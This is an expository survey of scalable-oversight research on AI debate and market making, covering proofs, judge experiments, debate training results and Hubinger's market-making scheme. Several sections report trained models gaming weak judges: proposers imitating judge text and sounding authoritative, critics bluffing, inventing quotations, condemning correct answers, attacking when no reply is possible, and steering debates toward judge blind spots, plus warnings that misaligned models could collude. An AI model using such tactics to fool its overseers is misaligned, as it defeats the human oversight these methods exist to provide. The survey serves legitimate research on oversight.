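All these proofs rely on the judge's answers to the small questions at the end. Doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, but it treats their answers as correct. If most people would overlook a flaw in a study, an honest debater has to predict that they will, and the final answer includes their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

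*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that an honest debater also gains nothing by exposing a flaw if the judge does not see it as one. Barnes and Christiano found that the small questions could be very hard to judge. In one of their honest arguments, the largest gap between the two sides on any final sub-claim was 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

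Even occasional random errors by the judge would make a dishonest Alice hard to detect. With a perfect judge, an honest Alice never loses under the October 2026 protocol, so a single loss shows that she was wrong. But suppose the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong. Over 3,000 debates with ρ equal to 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice would lose about 30 times, and a dishonest Alice, caught at the minimum rate the theorem guarantees, would lose about 33 times. Telling them apart reliably would take many thousands more debates or a judge who makes far fewer mistakes.

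## Tests of debate with weaker judges, human and machine

The proofs assume a judge who gets the final question right, so only experiments can show whether real judges decide better after a debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges who lacked information because they had not read the story that the debaters could quote, and debate helped them a lot. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested judges who saw everything the debaters saw but were less capable, and debate helped those judges little or not at all. Like the later studies below, both mainly used models that had not been trained on debate verdicts.

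### Hidden and visible evidence

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Experimenters normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to match debate, where one of the two debaters always does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits this baseline to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

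Khan and colleagues asked questions with two possible answers about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 arguments and keeping the one that seemed most likely to convince the judge. This made model judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more. The result depends on the marked quotations, since without them a dishonest debater could have invented a different plot without the judge being able to tell.

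Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions that Kenton and colleagues tested, but they point out that consultancy is probably an easy baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped on the three sets where an article was hidden from the judge, though not as much as letting the judge read the article. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

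In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, as a model would in ordinary use. Judges were as easily convinced by its wrong answers as by its right ones, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers and only slightly more of the right ones.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

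In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees, and both argue for their positions over two rounds. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither format forces a model to defend an answer it considers wrong, so the comparison is fairer than one between debate and ordinary consultancy.

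The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out from examples how one grid of colored squares turns into another. Hidden tests for the programming problems and hidden grids for the puzzles determined which solutions were correct.

Most solutions were correct, so a judge could score well on accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. The judge gives each solution one of two labels, "correct" or "incorrect", and each label has its own score:

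F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of times the judge gave the label correctly, b is the number of times it gave the label wrongly, and c is the number of times it failed to give the label when it should have. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two labels. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but it scores 0.82 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

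The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 compared with consultancy, in points (hundredths). Numbers followed by "B" are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
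| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's prompt. It fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate.

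Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, for example, judges approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of all verdicts after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. Wrongly approving a solution matters more in training than wrongly rejecting one, because it rewards the model for a mistake.

### When a critic is useful

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage, so the judge had little to learn from it.

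The judges also differed in how they treated criticism. Judges in the pairs that gained nearly always did some checking of their own, such as working through the program on an example. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. It tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking the claim.

One programming task was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge tried the examples supplied with the task and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a new test, which the program failed, and rejected it.

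The gpt-oss judge dismissed a similar warning. The critic correctly wrote that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and approved it with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is the better classifier and the judge checks what the critic says, but they call this a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, so better models may simply make better use of debate. A single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, produced the labels behind the figures for checking, and no human verified them.

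Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. The 2018 proposal needed replies because criticisms can be mistaken, but here the judge could often check a criticism directly. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, which the experiment did not test.

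A second model that only argues for its own solution is no substitute for a critic. When the researchers used two independent consultants instead of one on the two Qwen pairs, the larger judge's score did not change significantly and the smaller judge's fell by 5.6 points.

The critic helped the stronger judge less. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The smaller judge with a critic therefore did about as well as the larger judge without one.

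Experiments like these also need a reliable answer key. In an earlier study on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges far more likely to approve wrong programs. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tasks. One task was to list dates including both the first and the last day, so January 1 to 10 should give ten dates, but only programs that gave nine could pass the test. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's approval was counted as an error. They found problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

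### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The researchers dropped responses at random where necessary to keep the numbers of right and wrong believers roughly equal, so they could see whether debate corrects wrong beliefs and whether it overturns right ones.

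Each participant then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again.

In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The p-value, which is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, was .028 after correction for the number of tests. In the consultancy experiment, with 80 people, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

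The changes of mind show the difference more clearly:

| | Began wrong and switched | Began right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

People who read a debate were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. People who talked to a consultant were about equally likely to abandon either, as one would expect if they simply followed the consultant.

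The practical benefit is less certain. The 57.6% score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance in groups this small. In a further experiment, participants read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

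An earlier study had similar results with more familiar questions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct belief, the judge kept that belief only 49.3% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was 4.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

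### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges. The table gives the results for six judges whose instructions did not tell them what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
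| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, and only Gemma, a very small model, clearly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was just short of significance at the .05 level, so it may be chance. Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, so debate was not obviously worse for this judge.

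The researchers also told some judges to start from a particular belief, which was wrong half the time. This lowered their initial accuracy to around 50%. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.86%, but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept a false belief may only have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues got better results with a similar method. Model judges given the background and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

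The two 2026 studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that debate helps some model judges and not others, and only Carro and colleagues tested human judges. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, whereas Carro and colleagues' main figures compare a judge's answers before and after the debate.

The tasks differed in what a judge could check. A judge model can check a critic's claim about a program by working through the program, but it can check a claim about aviation policy in the 1970s only against its memory. Carro and colleagues also required one debater to defend a false statement in every debate, while Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution.

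Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why people, who knew little about the topics, gained more than models that already knew most of the answers. It also fits the hidden-story experiment. It does not explain why Gemma, which had more to learn than the other models, did worse after the debate. A judge probably also needs enough skill to tell a good argument from a bad one.

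### Juries

Several judges may do better than one. If three judges make independent errors, their majority is right about 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore increases the benefit of a debate that raises typical judges' accuracy from below 50% to above it.

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human method in the study. Both increases were statistically significant.

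Actual discussion did not improve accuracy. In groups that met in an online chat room, accuracy was 63.0% after members read the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it.

Voting did not significantly help juries of models, and seven judges were no better than three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because a copy in the minority often switched to the majority's answer even when its own was right. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge juries drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

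### When the debater is much stronger than the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight would fare as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. For an overseer rated G and an opponent rated H, the overseer's chance is:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

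Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They separately rated how well each model played each side of four oversight games, including debate. In these ratings, a player rated 400 points above its opponent wins about ten games in eleven.

In most of the debate tests, more capable models were better at judging but no better at persuading a judge when they debated. This is encouraging because it suggests that a better judge can help even when the debaters are very persuasive.

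The researchers used these trends to predict how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points above the initial overseer in general ability. The overseer could work up through models of intermediate strength, supervising each before relying on it to supervise the next. The predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the hidden traitor in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting malicious code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated wargame. The rates generally fell further for larger gaps.

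Debate leads mostly because of its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance. That rate is also extrapolated from models that were at most 274 points apart in general ability and debated only 20 questions from each of four sets.

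## Training a model on the verdicts of debates

Experiments with transcripts measure how well a judge handles arguments that models already tend to write. Training on the judge's verdicts is a harder test because it changes the arguments. A trick that fools the judge has little effect on the results of a transcript experiment if few solutions contain it, but training rewards the trick every time it works, so it may end up in nearly every solution.

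Training also has a different aim, which is to improve the model's own first answers, because developers will use the trained model without an opponent or a judge. The judge can make many mistakes during training, as long as right answers receive more reward than wrong ones on average.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about a text that the judge could not see. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

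### The Google DeepMind experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first evidence that training on debates reduces reward hacking. They used competition-style mathematics problems because a program can check the final answers. Apart from one comparison run, the main experiment used the true answers only to measure progress, because developers would not have them for tasks that need debate.

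Each debate had four steps:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour. Bob receives 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. It could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model in training began slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

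In the baseline, Alice had no opponent and the judge saw only her solution. In the comparison run, a program rewarded Alice when she reached the correct answer, which showed roughly how much the model could learn from perfect ratings.

The researchers measured hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

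Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones is 85% accurate and has an MCC of 0.58. If the judge later accepts 73 right answers and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC drops to 0.19.

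### What the opponent changed

The table shows the highest accuracy Alice reached on problems that were not in the training set.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without an opponent | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Perfect ratings were worth 4.7 points more than the judge's unaided ratings, and debate gained 2.1 of those points:

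(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Kenton and colleagues think what happened after the peak matters more. Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With Bob as her opponent, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. A developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method whose accuracy drops soon afterwards is hard to use safely.

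Without an opponent, Alice learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and insert text that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such imitations when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. When Bob opposed her, Alice did not develop the same habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

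Two simpler ways of helping the judge failed. Alice exploited the judge's errors faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The evidence for the higher peak comes from few training runs: three without an opponent, four with one and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also made the model learn four times more slowly in debates to keep training stable. Slower learning might delay hacking by itself, so the opponent may not explain all of the improvement.

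The 2018 proposal warned that debaters might forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. To look for such cycles, the researchers matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice and Bob both improved at first, but neither clearly improved after about 40% of training, and no obvious cycle appeared. The test could have missed a slow cycle because it compared only versions from nearby points in training.

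### A weaker judge and a second reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Alice now exploited it faster. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped more. With that reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it.

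This suggests a use for rebuttals, which had no measurable benefit when Elasky and colleagues showed debates to judges without training the debaters. But the exchanges were not very good. Bob often bluffed when facing the weakened judge, inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question. Alice answered with emphatic formatting and accusations. Her solutions improved anyway, perhaps because correct solutions were still the easiest to defend.

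### Misleading instructions and true labels

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before, with or without an opponent. With the weakened judge, they also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. The judge became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still recovered because the rewards overrode the instructions.

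Kenton and colleagues say this is a fairly mild test, because they did not try it on a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. In a post about the study, the team warns that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, and recommends starting debate training before models become misaligned.

To find out what was limiting Bob's performance, the researchers stopped training Alice and trained Bob, this time with the true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Bob could therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution without learning how to convince the judge that it was wrong.

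The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely. The task may also have contributed, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Even after Bob had exposed a bad step, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict. Ideally, debate should instead reduce the dispute to one small check.

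### Why the critiques had to be short

In early runs without a length limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's tendency to favour long critiques. His critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced Bob's reward if he went over. They did not limit his private reasoning. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, current models trained through debate will hack the judge by default.

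The length limit stops Bob from winning by writing more, but it may also leave him without room to explain a subtle error. In a long proof, for example, he might need several hundred words to show why a plausible step fails, and a judge who reads only a brief objection may reject it.

Bob's conduct would not matter much if Alice's answers were the only concern. The DeepMind team discards his critiques after training and compares him to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But even under the limit, his critiques contained words in capital letters and demands that the judge rule against Alice. The team took this as a sign that he was still exploiting the judge, and counts it among the method's main drawbacks.

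### Critics that made the judge reject right answers

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with less encouraging results. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters both proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and criticised them. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or another copy of the Qwen model.

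The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training an unopposed proposer and worse than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods did not clearly differ. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers had spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than those for the baseline.

The Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

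Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training depends on differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones, a right answer is still four times as likely to be rewarded. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, right and wrong answers get the same reward, so the proposer can't learn to prefer right ones. That would explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a length limit.

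### Was the task too easy?

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training and could judge solutions well. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's model could still improve a lot at solving problems and criticising solutions.

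Easy problems could encourage bluffing, but they cannot be the whole explanation. If nearly all solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections will seldom find a real mistake to report. Yet DeepMind's own critic exploited the judge on harder problems as soon as it could write at length. Wells and colleagues saw the same behaviour with both judges. It was slower and milder with the Qwen judge, which was almost perfect at the start, than with the Llama judge, which had far more room for improvement. If easy judging were the cause, one would expect the opposite.

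The length of the critiques may matter more. A limit of 768 tokens per turn allows nearly 600 English words, about four times DeepMind's highest limit. Neither study varied length and difficulty separately, so repeating the Wells experiment with 150-word critiques would help show whether length matters.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, has no reason to be honest, and speaks last. The same was true of DeepMind's main experiment, which may be why it needed a length limit. DeepMind's results with the weakened judge also fit this explanation, since giving Alice the last word made the judge more reliable. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics when the proposer can show that their objections are spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

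### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues, used selection as a cheaper stand-in. Their models wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If k is a solution's rank among N, counting up from the worst, the chance of keeping it is:

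(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and n equal to 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if the choice were random. A larger n simulates stronger training. Critics could select their most damaging critiques in the same way.

When the proposer selected solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy rose by about 20 points on visual puzzles. On programming problems, accuracy fell even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic prevented this drop in accuracy, and letting the critic select its strongest critiques made almost no further difference. Adding a reply improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

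These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Gould and colleagues got nearly all the benefit from a critic that was only given instructions. However, their main tests covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small gain from a stronger critic.

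Training can also discover and spread a trick that works on every question, which selection cannot do because it picks among answers to one question at a time. DeepMind's experiment suggests that such tricks are important. Alice's gains on the training problems carried over to new problems better when a judge supplied the reward than when the true answers did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic might therefore be good enough for choosing among ten attempts at a question but fail over thousands of training steps.

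It is also unclear why an opponent helps. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) returned to judging images from a few revealed parts, and varied how hard the debaters searched for winning moves. When the judge was fixed, a lone adviser became less helpful as it searched harder, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the same judge's verdicts on several random selections of parts. The opponent seemed mainly to limit how much the other debater could exploit the judge, and did little to reveal truths the judge would otherwise have missed. When the researchers also trained the judge, debate did about as well as the lone adviser.

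### Errors that a debater can predict

A judge's consistent errors are especially dangerous when debaters can choose what the judge has to decide. Such errors could let a dishonest debater win, according to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). Voudouris explains in the abstract of a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

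Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge is always wrong about ten of them. The judge is right on 99% of the claims, but a debater who knows the other ten and can steer the debate to one of them may win every time. If the judge instead erred at random 1% of the time on every claim, no claim would be a better target than any other. Asking the judge eight times, as DeepMind did, would not correct errors the judge makes every time.

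Human judges also make errors that a debater could learn to exploit. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, one debater used an argument designed to exploit a known bias. Of the 196 explanations that judges wrote after those debates, 121 (62%) came from judges who had sided with that debater. Training a model on such verdicts would reward whatever produced that advantage.

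Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, but they help only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. Carro and colleagues tested juries of model judges and found no significant benefit from voting. Their experiments used fixed statements, so the results show how juries do on typical claims, whereas Voudouris and his co-authors are concerned with the worst claim a debater could reach.

DeepMind's experiment did not test this danger directly either, because Bob wrote one critique of one solution and could not lead the judge through a long chain of smaller claims. Mathematics also gives the judge something firm to check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect when the question involves values or has no clear answer. They think the most important open problem is whether debate training works on such questions. The results are hard to measure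 without an answer key, so they suggest training small models and using a stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of the key.

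## AI safety via market making

Market making trains a model to predict the judge's verdict instead of training models to win it, as debate does. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) aims for a model that can state what the judge would think after hearing every argument that might change their mind.

The method trains two models, a predictor and an adversary. After training, developers keep the predictor and throw the adversary away.

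### The algorithm

For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and states the probability p that the judge will finally say yes.
2. The adversary sees the prediction and writes the argument it expects to change it most.
3. The predictor reads the new argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing or the rounds run out.
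4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final opinion, p*, which can be any probability from 0 to 1.

The predictor then receives a score for each prediction it made:

p* log p + (1 − p*) log(1 − p)

This is the log score with the judge's opinion in place of an event, so it is highest when p equals p*. The adversary's reward for an argument is the size of the change it causes in the prediction.

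Suppose the question is whether a supplement improves sleep, and the judge ends up giving a 30% probability that it does. The exchange might go like this:

| Prediction | Predictor's score | Adversary's next argument | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | A large trial found a benefit | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −1.19 | The journal retracted that trial, and smaller ones found nothing | 0.5 |
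| 0.3 | −0.61 | Nothing that changes the prediction | 0 |

If the predictor already has information about the retraction, it can learn to predict 0.3 at the start, because that will be the judge's final opinion. The adversary then gets no reward. Someone using the trained predictor would get the opinion they would have reached after the whole exchange, without reading it.

Hubinger also describes a version for open-ended questions. The predictor gives a probability to every text that the judge might write as a final answer, which language models can do. The adversary's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the old prediction fits the new one:

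Σ new(a) × log(new(a) / old(a))

The sum runs over all possible answers a. It is zero if the prediction stays the same, and 0.19 if the prediction on a yes-or-no question changes from 0.5 to 0.8. Hubinger argues that on open-ended questions, debate finds the judge's opinion after the judge has heard the two most convincing positions, while market making finds it after the judge has heard all the convincing ones.

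### Why a stable price means something

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. Here the event is the judge answering yes at the end. The predictor sets the price, as a market maker does, and the adversary is a trader who can change the outcome by giving the judge an argument.

Suppose a "yes" share costs p dollars and a "no" share costs 1 − p. The trader buys some shares and then makes an argument that moves the probability of a yes to q. One dollar buys 1/p yes shares, each now worth q on average, or 1/(1 − p) no shares, each worth 1 − q. The expected profit per dollar is therefore:

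q/p − 1 on yes shares, or (1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 on no shares

If the price is 0.5 and an argument raises the probability to 0.8, "yes" shares earn 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6, or 60 cents on the dollar, and "no" shares lose the same amount. An argument that lowered the probability to 0.1 would be more profitable, because "no" shares would then earn 80 cents on the dollar. The trader does best by finding the argument that moves the probability furthest and buying the matching shares before presenting it.

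These profits equal the size of the change divided by the price of the shares, so a change of the same size earns more on the cheaper shares. At a price of 0.2, raising the probability by 0.1 earns 50 cents per dollar spent, while lowering it by 0.1 earns 12.5 cents. In training, the adversary's reward isn't divided by the price, so both changes earn the same reward.

If no argument can move the probability, the adversary cannot profit. A stable price therefore suggests that the judge would keep the same opinion whatever else they heard, including arguments that nobody has made. Hubinger describes this as a sort of reflective equilibrium. Strictly, a stable price rules out only single arguments that would change the prediction. Two facts that matter only in combination might each leave the price unchanged if the adversary does not have room to state both at once.

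### Selling information in slivers

The method resembles an older scheme for getting the truth from an informant you do not trust. In Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, the buyer can verify each piece of evidence, but the informant chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer. Grace proposes paying the informant every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. An informant who left the buyer with the wrong conclusion would miss a payment, because revealing the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind again.

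The buyer could cheat by changing their mind without admitting it. To prevent this, Grace suggests that the buyer commit in advance to act or bet on whatever belief they officially hold at the end. The informant doesn't have to share or even understand the buyer's values, so the scheme could also work for questions about what the buyer ought to do.

According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano eventually concluded that Grace's scheme would not work, because the informant could earn more by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Suppose the buyer leans very slightly towards no, and the informant has three equally strong facts on each side. Revealing all the facts for yes and then all the facts for no changes the buyer's mind twice. Revealing them one at a time, alternating between the sides, changes it six times.

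An adversary in market making would have a similar reason to hold back evidence. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5, each fact changes the odds by a factor of three, and the predictor takes each fact at face value. If the adversary gives three facts for yes together, the prediction rises to 0.96. Three facts for no then bring it back to 0.5, for a total reward of about 0.93. If the adversary instead alternates single facts, the prediction goes to 0.75 and back three times, for a total reward of 1.5, but this takes six rounds instead of two. If the rounds run out early, the judge has only part of the evidence.

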